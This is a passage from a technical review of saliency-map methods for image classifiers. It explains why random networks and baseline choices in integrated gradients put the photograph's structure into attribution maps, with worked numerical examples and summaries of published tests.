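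On VGG-16, LRP keeps more of the ranking than any other method in the table. *Playing the Network Backward* introduces a relative of LRP that keeps even more on the transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The paper also compares the routes along which attribution travels back through the network, to measure how much the underlying calculation changes. These routes differed between the trained and random networks about as much as between two independent random networks, even where the maps remained similar. Similar maps therefore do not prove that the calculation ignored the weights. The paper acknowledges that this does not make such a map adequate for debugging, because the user sees only the map.

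The 2018 failure is still the most cited finding about guided backpropagation, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and none of the recent repetitions overturns it. Researchers still include the method in comparisons. In Zimmermann and Loho's benchmark in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), guided backpropagation at an early layer of VGG-16 scored 0.63 for placing attribution on the object, against 0.55 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for a random map. A method that highlights the details of a centred object can score well on such a measure without revealing much about the network.

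Several methods designed for transformers have passed tests run by their own developers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that rank and Pearson correlations are low after randomisation. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) describes its maps as destroyed, and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) finds that maps from the Grad-ECLIP method "change visibly". The last two rely on a handful of example pictures, which are relevant to what a viewer perceives but cannot establish how often a visible change occurs.

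The largest network in any of these repetitions is ViT-L/16, which has about 303 million parameters and is one of the models Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They randomised ten layers chosen at random and measured how far the correlation between the maps fell. Pretraining on a large dataset typically made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently make them agree better with the regions people had marked as relevant.

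## Why does a network with random weights yield a recognisable picture?

Randomising a network's weights leaves the photograph and the architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) unchanged. Shapes from the photograph can still appear in the saliency map when the method multiplies by pixel values, when edges in the photograph switch convolutional units on or off, or when the method alters the rules of backpropagation.

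### Multiplying a photograph by random numbers

The simplest case is a linear model, whose score is Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. If the weights are random, the gradient map is a picture of those weights and looks like television static. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give wᵢxᵢ instead. Adebayo and colleagues describe such a map as a noisy version of the input image.

A strip of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. Below, u and v are two sets of random numbers that stand for the gradients of two unrelated random networks. The last two rows give the absolute values of the products, each divided by the largest value in its row, as in a typical display.

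| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| u | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| v | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Map from u | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Map from v | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0 |

Both maps have dark ends and a bright shape at pixels 4 to 6, so a viewer would see the same object in both, even though the brightest pixel is pixel 5 in one and pixel 4 in the other. The correlation between the absolute values of u and v is −0.55, while the correlation between the absolute values of the products is 0.82. With the signs kept, the correlation between the products is −0.19. Integrated gradients showed the same contrast in the randomisation tests.

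Other random numbers would produce the same effect. On average, the absolute value of a product is the pixel's brightness times a constant, so the expected map is the photograph scaled by that constant. Noise in individual pixels makes the map grainy, but the eye blends neighbouring pixels. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the average over an evenly lit patch of 100 pixels typically varies by only about 8 percent.

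Adebayo and colleagues tried this by multiplying pictures by pairs of random vectors. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, describe the two products as visually quite similar. They also explain why real gradients are not simply random numbers. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to each unit's input), doubling every pixel doubles the score, and in general S(λx) = λS(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

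Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = S(x)

So the products of each pixel value and its gradient must add up to the score, which ties the gradient to the picture. In trained networks, Gupta and Arora found a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between the picture and the gradient of the predicted class. For two independent random vectors of 10,000 numbers, it would be about 0.01. The similarity is well above chance but still weak, so much of what a viewer sees could come from the photograph itself.

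Gupta and Arora's remedy is to compute a map for every class and keep a pixel only if its score for the chosen class is the highest positive or the lowest negative score across all classes. In a random network, no class has an advantage, so few pixels remain. They estimate the share kept as 1/k for k classes. Counting both the highest and the lowest scores makes it closer to 2/k, which is still only 2 pixels in 1,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their maps for VGG-19 became almost blank when they randomised any one layer.

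Multiplication also affects maps of trained networks. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, used a grey baseline and saw many false positives where pixels were much lighter or darker than the grey.

### How edges switch units on and off

Plain gradients involve no multiplication by the picture, yet they can still trace its edges. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The same network in one dimension has a filter of three weights:

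S(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(zᵢ), where zᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁

Pixel i affects three units: unit i + 1 with weight w₋₁, unit i with weight w₀ and unit i − 1 with weight w₁. A ReLU passes on a change only while it is active. If aᵢ is 1 when zᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, the gradient is

∂S/∂xᵢ = aᵢ₊₁w₋₁ + aᵢw₀ + aᵢ₋₁w₁

No pixel values appear in this formula. The picture affects the gradient only by determining which units are active, so the gradient changes only where the pattern of active units changes.

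Suppose the random filter is (1, −2, 1.5). In a flat region of brightness b, each unit receives b − 2b + 1.5b = 0.5b, so all units are active and the gradient is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. The table shows a jump in brightness from 0.2 to 1.0, with the flat regions continuing beyond both ends of the strip.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
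| Unit's input zᵢ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active (aᵢ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the first bright pixel, the unit receives 0.2 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.3 and switches off. One weight therefore drops out of the gradient at each of pixels 4, 5 and 6, leaving gradients of −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 1 − 2 = −1.0. The flat regions on either side have the same gradient, although one is five times as bright as the other. In a display of absolute values, the edge would appear as a bright line on an even grey background.

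Another random filter would usually mark the same edge. For example, reversing all the signs gives the filter (−1, 2, −1.5), whose units are inactive everywhere except at pixel 5. The gradient is then zero in the flat regions and −1, 2, −1.5 around the edge, so the line appears on a black background. However, a filter with only positive weights marks no edges, because its units are always active. The original filter also does not mark faint edges. When the brightness rises, the unit switches off only if the bright side is more than twice as bright as the dark side. Every upward step above this threshold produces the same three numbers, so the map does not show how strong the contrast is.

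In two dimensions, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of nine units are active, so it can take at most 512 values. Adebayo and colleagues show that the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all act like edge detectors on this network. They tentatively suggest that a similar principle applies to stacked layers. Some caution is needed because the plain gradient of a deep random network usually looks like noise. The small network adds up its units with equal positive weights, so their contributions don't cancel. In a deep network, random weights above the first layer are as often negative as positive, and most of the pattern cancels out.

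### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Guided backpropagation prevents this cancellation by discarding negative signals on the backward pass. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that, under certain assumptions, the method approximately reproduces the input image in a random network, whichever class it is meant to explain.

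Their network applies N filters wᵢ to each small patch y of the picture, then a ReLU, and multiplies each result by an output weight Vᵢ. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The map adds up the following sum over all patches, each in its own place:

Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) · wᵢ · [1 if wᵢ · y > 0, otherwise 0]

For the plain gradient, h(V) is V. For guided backpropagation, it is max(V, 0). The core of the proof has three steps:

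1. When N is large, the sum is close to N times its average term. The output weights and filters are independent, so this average is the average of h(V) times the average of the filters that are active for the patch.
2. The average of max(V, 0) is c/√(2π). The average of V is zero, so the plain gradient leaves only noise.
3. Random filters point equally in all directions, and the ReLU keeps those on the same side as the patch. Their sideways parts cancel, leaving an average of c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch when treated as a vector.

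Guided backpropagation therefore returns a copy of each patch, scaled by c²/(2π‖y‖). If all patches have the same length ‖y‖, the overlapping copies add up to the picture. In real photographs, dark patches are shorter vectors than bright ones, so dividing by the length brightens them. The shapes remain, but the result should be closer to the photograph with evened-out contrast than to an exact copy.

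The number of filters needed to recover the picture depends on the size of the patch. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels with three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiment, 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognisable cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise, because each unit was connected to the whole picture. Even when they shrank the picture to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the result was worse than with a convolutional network of 64 filters. So the recovery depends on small local filters as well as on the altered backward rule.

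DeconvNet, an earlier method, also keeps only positive returning signals, but it does not exclude units that were inactive for the picture. All the random filters therefore contribute, their average is zero, and the map is noise. The picture reappears when the network has max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. That value usually comes from an active unit, so pooling excludes most of the inactive units that DeconvNet would otherwise include. This selection is imperfect, which may explain the odd texture in DeconvNet's maps.

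For deeper networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first layer still behaves approximately like independent random numbers. With a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph. With the trained VGG-16, they reproduced less of it, because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and filter out many other patches.

The theory is less certain for trained networks. Nie and colleagues conclude that the maps for two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer must be nearly the same because the weights leading to them have similar histograms. Similar histograms do not guarantee this, since the same weights could be arranged differently. Their experiments provide better evidence. Switching between two randomly chosen classes barely changed the guided backpropagation maps, on average over 10,000 photographs. The maps also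 stayed almost the same when a tiny alteration caused the network to classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed greatly in both cases.

These maps do depend on the early layers. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred them, whereas replacing the trained fully connected layers with random ones made almost no difference. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomised. The complete insensitivity reported in the original randomisation tests was therefore partly due to a software error, although the insensitivity to later layers is real.

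### Why positive-only rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues explain a related failure in methods that pass back only positive contributions, including one variant of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. All three use the z⁺ rule, which divides each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For a given picture, each layer then acts as a matrix with no negative entries, and the saliency map is the product of these matrices applied to the output.

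Two pixels and two classes illustrate the consequence. Suppose every layer has the matrix

Z = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A score of 1 for class A starts as (1, 0) and becomes (0.8, 0.2) after one layer, while a score of 1 for class B starts as (0, 1) and becomes (0.3, 0.7). Each further layer halves the difference. After two layers, the results are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.55), and after ten they are about (0.600, 0.400) and (0.599, 0.401). A viewer could not tell the two maps apart.

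Sixt and colleagues prove that such products converge to a rank-one matrix, C = cγᵀ. Multiplying C by any vector v from the later layers gives Cv = (γ · v)c, which always has the pattern c. The later layers can only change the pattern's scale or reverse its sign, and per-image scaling removes the scale.

The proof treats the columns of the product as arrows. Their entries are all non-negative, so the arrows lie within a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with mixtures of the existing arrows, which cannot point outside this cone. The cosine of the widest angle between any two arrows therefore never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, it must converge. The limit must be 1, meaning that the arrows approach a single direction, because a lower limit would require the cosine to keep growing by at least a fixed factor until it exceeded 1. The theorem requires the matrices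 to have a bounded size and to approach a limit, and it excludes limits with a zero column or two perpendicular columns.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, and small convolutional filters mix information across the picture slowly, so later layers can still make whole regions of a map brighter or darker. To measure convergence in practice, Sixt and colleagues sent different random vectors back from a late layer and compared the results for 200 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods with altered rules. The converging methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class. For a photograph containing a Persian cat and a spaniel, the positive-only LRP map was almost the same whichever animal it was supposed to explain.

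DeepLIFT was an exception because its rule lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This strongly supports their explanation, because they changed only the suspected cause and the predicted failure appeared. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method.

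Under the z⁺ rule, the pattern c comes from the early layers' weights and their activations for the photograph. Losing the later layers does not by itself make a map look like the photograph. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) connect this with the theory of image recovery and show that guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP and deep Taylor decomposition all filter out negative terms in a way that pulls the result towards the input. Their version of the recovery theorem requires only that the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, not that they are normally distributed.

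Weights drawn from a ring meet this condition without being normally distributed, and in a random VGG-16 they recovered the picture about as well as normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 did much worse and distorted the colours. Zheng and colleagues count this against the earlier theory, but its theorem assumes normally distributed weights and does not apply to others. The experiment shows that this assumption was stricter than necessary, but does not refute the earlier explanation.

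They also compared randomising the top layers with deleting most of their weights. Deletion removed much of the map's content, so these methods do respond to some changes in the top layers. Deletion disrupts the recovery process, which random weights leave intact. The result is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' theorem, which excludes zero columns of the kind that deletion can produce. But it suggests that a randomisation test is a poor guide to how a map responds to other changes in a network.

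### What an untrained architecture contributes

Even with random weights, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, combines neighbouring pixels and largely preserves the positions of shapes. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which random convolutional features were useful inputs for a trained classifier. They also cite the deep image prior, which starts with random weights and fits them to a single damaged picture. The fitted network can remove noise or fill in missing parts without having seen any other pictures. So the architecture favours certain kinds of picture, but it contains no information about what a junco or a fracture is.

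A map that reflects only a network's architecture can still help explain that architecture. For example, Nie and colleagues noticed grid-like textures in the maps of ResNet-50 and suspected that its skip connections caused them. Someone comparing designs could use such a map to see which details each one transmits. The map cannot explain why a network predicted "cat" and not "dog", because other weights would have given much the same map with a different prediction. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes failures of this kind to users applying a method to a question it was not designed to answer.

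Most disputed methods fall in between, since their maps also depend on the trained early layers. Sixt and colleagues concede that this may be enough for some tasks, such as highlighting signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details predict the disease and nothing in the scan points to another class. Even then, the map would not show whether the later layers used those details.

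Zheng and colleagues argue that the maps show the information a network uses rather than a score for each pixel. To test this, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into a trained ResNet-18 as if they were photographs. When the network responded to a map much as it had to the original picture, its original prediction was more likely to be correct. This is evidence that the maps carry information relevant to the trained network. But the test measured the network's response, and a person looking at the map would not necessarily find the same information.

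### The resemblance to edge detectors

The simplest edge detector subtracts the value of the left-hand neighbour from each pixel. For the strip that jumps from 0.2 to 1.0, it gives 0.8 at pixel 5 and zero everywhere else. The gradient of the random one-layer network also peaks at pixel 5, so the viewer looks at the same place in both displays.

Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps of a trained VGG-16 with the edge detector's output on photographs and found that they looked very similar at first glance. The network's maps left out some of the background, which the edge detector cannot do. Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything except the edges in a photograph. The resulting guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked similar to those of the full photograph. Kokhlikyan and colleagues object that integrated gradients do not necessarily act as an edge detector,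 because the structure largely disappears without the input multiplier.

Adebayo and colleagues warn that edges make viewers prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. A viewer who knows that the network predicted "junco" sees the outline of a beak and a wing and takes them as the reasons for the prediction. A random network's map would show the outline too, but the viewer sees only one map and has no reason to doubt this interpretation.

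An outline can also mislead the viewer about why the network classified an image as it did. Sixt and colleagues point to research in which convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape and classified a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A map that traced the figure's contours would encourage the viewer to think the network had relied on shape.

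## How does the baseline put structure into integrated gradients?

When the network is random, the baseline largely determines which picture appears in the map, because integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

### A noisy picture of the difference

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors:

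IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Gᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, averaged along the path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that the other factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, comes from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, pixel i moves from x′ᵢ to xᵢ at a constant speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and it changes the score at a rate equal to its gradient times this speed.

Suppose someone draws a network's weights at random many times and computes the map for the same photograph and baseline each time. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ stays fixed, so averaging over the draws (written E) gives

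E|IGᵢ| = |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · E|Gᵢ|

If E|Gᵢ| has about the same value c at every pixel, then

E|IGᵢ| ≈ c · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

The expected map thus shows how far the photograph is from the baseline at each pixel, and any single random network produces a grainy version of it.

The assumption of equal gradient sizes can fail because of the architecture. Pixels at the border of a picture feed into fewer filter positions than pixels in the middle, and filters that skip positions cover some pixels more often than others. The gradients can then add a frame or a grid to the map.

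The assumption can also fail because edges in the photograph switch units on and off. In the one-layer network with the filter (1, −2, 1.5), the gradient was 0.5 in flat regions and −0.5, 2.5 and −1.0 around a jump in brightness from 0.2 to 1.0. That network has no biases, so darkening the whole picture leaves the same units active, and the gradient is constant along the path from black. Integrated gradients are therefore 0.1 on the dark side, 0.5 on the bright side and up to 2.5 at the edge. The map shows the brightness of the photograph, and the failed assumption adds a bright line along the edge.

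Training also breaks the assumption, because it makes the gradients larger at pixels the network uses. Viewers hope to see which pixels those are, but the map still multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

### Checking the result on a linear model

For a linear model with the score S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, the gradient is wᵢ at every point of the path, so

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

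These attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), as completeness requires. Any other path between the two images gives the same attributions, because a linear model's gradient is constant. Changing only the path therefore cannot remove the image difference x − x′ from the map.

Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for a zero baseline, and so do Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) in *Back to the Baseline*. The mistake comes from differentiating S(αx) with respect to x, which gives αwᵢ. The formula uses the gradient with respect to the interpolated image, which is wᵢ. Integrating the extra α from 0 to 1 produces the factor of ½. With weights (2, 1), an input of (1, 3), a black baseline and b = 0, the score is 5. The correct attributions, 2 and 3, add up to this score, while the halved ones add up to only 2.5. The error does not affect how a map looks, because it halves every pixel's attribution.

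### What different baselines would show

The table shows the rule for a greyscale photograph whose pixels have brightness x between 0 and 1. The maximum distance baseline makes each pixel black or white, whichever is further from x.

| Baseline | Distance from the photograph | Expected map of a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Black | x | The photograph |
| White | 1 − x | Its negative |
| Mid-grey | distance of x from 0.5 | Black and white areas bright, mid-greys dark |
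| Blurred copy | distance of x from its blurred value | Fine detail and edges |
| Maximum distance | the larger of x and 1 − x | Like mid-grey, but with less contrast |

A random-noise baseline leaves a faint picture of the photograph under the noise. If each baseline pixel is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, its expected distance from a photograph pixel of brightness x is x² − x + ½. This is 0.5 for black and white pixels and 0.25 for mid-grey ones. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that a random baseline will also match some pixels closely by chance, which darkens them in the map for no good reason.

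Averaging over many baselines reduces this problem. Expected gradients, the best-known version, draws the baseline x′ from a distribution D and the position α on the path from the range 0 to 1:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

D is usually the set of training images. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) uses this method because it was unclear what a reasonable baseline would be for a medical image. On a linear model, however, the average attribution for pixel i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the pixel's average value in D. Averaging over thousands of baselines then gives the same result as using the mean image as the only baseline, and a pixel that equals its mean gets zero attribution.

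In a non-linear random network, the gradients differ from one baseline to the next. If they were independent, the typical size of the attribution would be proportional to √((xᵢ − mᵢ)² + vᵢ), where vᵢ is the variance of pixel i in D. Pixels at the mean would no longer be black, but among pixels with the same variance, those further from the mean would still look brighter. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

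Replacing one of these baselines with another changes the artefact without removing it. An exception is the Gaussian baseline, which is the photograph plus random noise. The photograph and the baseline differ only by that noise, which does not depend on the photograph unless clipping at black and white alters it. But a noisy copy still contains most of the photograph's information, so it represents missing information poorly.

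### An all-zero baseline on a radiograph

The table uses a schematic chest X-ray with a black margin of brightness 0, lungs of 0.2 and bones of 0.8. It gives the expected size of a random network's attributions, with each column divided by its largest value. The last column is for a linear model and averages the signed attributions from the black and white baselines.

| Region | Black baseline | White baseline | Average of both |
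|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lung | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bone | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The random network seems to rely on the skeleton when the baseline is black, and on the lungs and empty margin when it is white. Averaging the two maps makes lung and bone look equally important, because their pixel values, 0.2 and 0.8, are the same distance from 0.5.

The same factors apply to a trained network. With an all-zero baseline, a lung pixel needs an average gradient four times as large as a bone pixel's to look equally bright in the saliency map, and a pocket of air with a brightness of 0.05 needs one 16 times as large. The baseline therefore brightens bones, metal implants and white lettering in the map, and dims dark signs of disease, such as the air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*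 (2020) rejected a black baseline for skin photographs because melanomas are often black.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, measured the baseline's effect on maps from trained classifiers by comparing the maps with regions that experts had marked. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect match. As expected from the multiplier, the all-zero baseline scored higher for brain tumours, which mostly look bright on the scans (0.39, against 0.21 for an all-white baseline), while the all-white baseline scored slightly higher for pneumothorax.

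An all-zero baseline can be grey rather than black, because many programs subtract the average brightness from a picture and divide by the standard deviation before passing it to the network. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, the margin, lung and bone become −2, −1 and 2, and zero stands for a medium grey. The random network's map would then show margin and bone equally bright and the lungs half as bright. Readers need to know how the software prepared the image to tell what a zero baseline hides.

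### The same network with shifted pixel values

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based a test on this ambiguity. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network that takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the second network's first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and gradients and give the same output for every digit. Both are 98.3 percent accurate.

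With an all-zero baseline, the integrated gradients maps for the two networks differed. Zero is the background value in the first network's inputs, but the value of a fully white stroke in the second's. The maps were identical when Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the data as the baseline, which is black for both networks.

This remedy failed when they added a checkerboard to every picture instead of the constant. The biases again cancelled the change, but the squares appeared in the maps with either baseline. They also calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. The multiplier put the added picture into the maps even though these networks were trained, accurate and built to ignore it.

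Integrated gradients have a partial defence in affine scale invariance, a property listed in *Attribution in Scale and Space* by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan. Under this property, attributions stay the same if the input and the baseline are shifted or rescaled in the same way. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would therefore remove it from the map. The distortion comes from using an old baseline with new data, which is easy to avoid if the user knows about the change. Kindermans and colleagues note that anyone looking at the map would notice the cat, but that similar distortions would be harder to spot in audio or text.

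### Testing alternatives on photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the problem on Inception V4, a network trained on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale stay dark in the map. Baselines of other constant colours likewise leave pixels of their own colour dark.

The article also compares baselines by ablation, removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the class score falls. On 1,000 correctly classified photographs, uniform noise and training images beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so a test may favour a baseline that resembles how it removes pixels. When the test removed a box around the map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise, possibly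 because the objects were usually in the middle of the photograph. The article does not name a best baseline.

Judging the maps by eye can also mislead. In another of the article's experiments, the brightness of a patch in the corner of each MNIST picture revealed the digit's class, and the network relied heavily on the patch. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the patch, but the output of an edge detector looked like the more sensible explanation because it traced the digit.

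### XRAI and Blur IG

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a black beetle on a bright background. A black baseline highlights the background and leaves the middle of the beetle dark. They therefore combine the attributions from a black and a white baseline. They argue that this gives every pixel an equal chance, because its distances from black and white, x and 1 − x, add up to 1.

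This argument works for absolute values but not for signed attributions. On a linear model, the signed attributions are wᵢxᵢ with a black baseline and wᵢ(xᵢ − 1) with a white one. Their average is wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), the same as with a single mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels now get zero attribution instead of black ones. Adding the absolute values gives |wᵢ|, which does not depend on the photograph. This comes closest to fixing the problem, but it loses completeness and the signs, and XRAI needs both.

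Kapishnikov and colleagues report that the combined baselines pass a randomisation test on MNIST. The map looked random for a network trained on shuffled labels and highlighted the digit for a properly trained one. But almost every MNIST pixel is black or white, and both are 0.5 away from mid-grey, so the multiplier is nearly constant. It could not have revealed the digit in this test, even if the same method would reveal the contents of a photograph full of greys.

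Combining baselines improves the score on the paper's main measure. The test blurs a photograph, sharpens it again starting with the pixels of highest attribution, and records how quickly the network regains confidence in the original class. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.515 with a black baseline, 0.575 with black and white, and 0.623 with four random baselines. An edge detector scored 0.473. On an Inception network, black and white scored slightly higher than the random baselines, at 0.601 against 0.595.

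XRAI also cuts the photograph into overlapping segments, sums the attributions in each, and builds the map from the segments with the highest sums relative to their area. This raised the ResNet-50 score to 0.749. However, as with LIME's patches, the segment boundaries come from the photograph, so they would appear even in a random network's map. Xu and colleagues observe that the segmentation does not depend on the model and makes the map more visually coherent but less faithful.

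Their own method, Blur IG, follows a path that gradually sharpens a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, instead of the usual path that brightens a black image. They argue that blurring only destroys features, whereas mixing a photograph with noise can create new ones. In their starfish example, a random baseline produced spurious highlights away from the animal.

If L is the photograph at blur level α, the attribution is

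BlurIG = ∫ (∂S/∂L) · (∂L/∂α) dα, where ∂L/∂α = ¼∇²L

The integral runs from the heaviest blur to none. The Laplacian term, ∇²L, measures how a pixel differs from its surroundings, and Xu and colleagues note that applying it to a blurred image is a standard way to detect edges. The method therefore multiplies the gradients by the output of an edge detector at every level of blur.

Xu and colleagues say that Blur IG eliminates the need for a baseline, but the user must still choose how much blur to start with. On a linear model, Blur IG gives each pixel its weight wᵢ times the difference between the photograph and its most blurred copy at that pixel, the same result as integrated gradients with that copy as the baseline. A random network's map would therefore still contain the photograph. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are biased, integrated gradients towards colours that differ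 from the baseline and Blur IG towards shape. In a photograph of a baboon, integrated gradients with a greyscale baseline highlighted the pink face and bottom, while Blur IG highlighted the head and limbs.

Blur IG's measured gains were small. Compared with boxes people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.738, against 0.729 for black and white baselines and 0.710 for a black baseline alone. For diabetic eye disease, it scored 0.831, against 0.828 for a black baseline.

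### A healthy copy as the baseline

Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical baseline should be a plausible healthy version of the same patient's image. They produced such images, called counterfactuals, with two kinds of generative model. Replacing an all-zero baseline with counterfactuals from the better model for each dataset raised the match with the experts' marks from 0.39 to 0.45 for brain tumours. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for pressure recordings of the oesophagus, in which disease can show up as missing pressure.

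They also prove that a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the input only in the diseased pixels, gives zero attribution everywhere else. They present this as an advantage, but it follows from the multiplier alone and holds for any network, so a random network's map would also be dark outside the diseased pixels. Viewers would find this artefact the most convincing of all, because the difference between the input and the baseline already shows where the disease is.

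Their results give some idea of how much the trained network adds. For brain tumours, the plain difference between the image and its counterfactual, which uses no gradients, scored only 0.16. The real counterfactuals were imperfect. They differed from the input in many healthy places, and the gradients helped to reduce the weight of those differences. For the pressure recordings, the plain difference scored 0.33, about the same as integrated gradients with the same counterfactual, but it put more of its total outside the marked region. These scores measure plausibility, so they cannot show whether the network used the marked region.

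### Why tests have not settled the choice

Ablation tests also have a baseline problem, because they must replace the removed pixels with something. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking in the deletion test depended strongly on the replacement. They prove that this happens even for a linear model, where integrated gradients and gradient times input are optimal if the test sets pixels to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise to them.

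The ranking was more stable in the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced picture and restores the most important pixels first. But about 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the test mostly measured how the network handles them. The deletion score came mainly from more normal pictures.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the picture close to the training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both, and those that removed more information also moved the pictures further from the training data. The network confidently predicted a class for many images that look empty to a person.

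Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the model, so they generate an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. The resulting images looked very different for different networks, but offered a better compromise than the other replacements. *FRInGe* (2026) similarly defines a baseline without information as one for which the network is maximally uncertain about the class. Picard and colleagues tested their image for evaluating maps, not as a baseline for integrated gradients. If it were used as one, a random network's map would still show the distance between the photograph and that image.

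They also argue that a replacement should not depend on the photograph, which conflicts with the case for counterfactuals. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model filling in the background would put the snow back, so the test would miss what the network relied on. The same could happen when the baseline is a healthy version of a chest X-ray. If a classifier detects a collapsed lung by the drainage tube and the healthy version still has the tube, the tube gets zero attribution. A baseline close to the input keeps the path realistic, but anything the two images share gets zero attribution.

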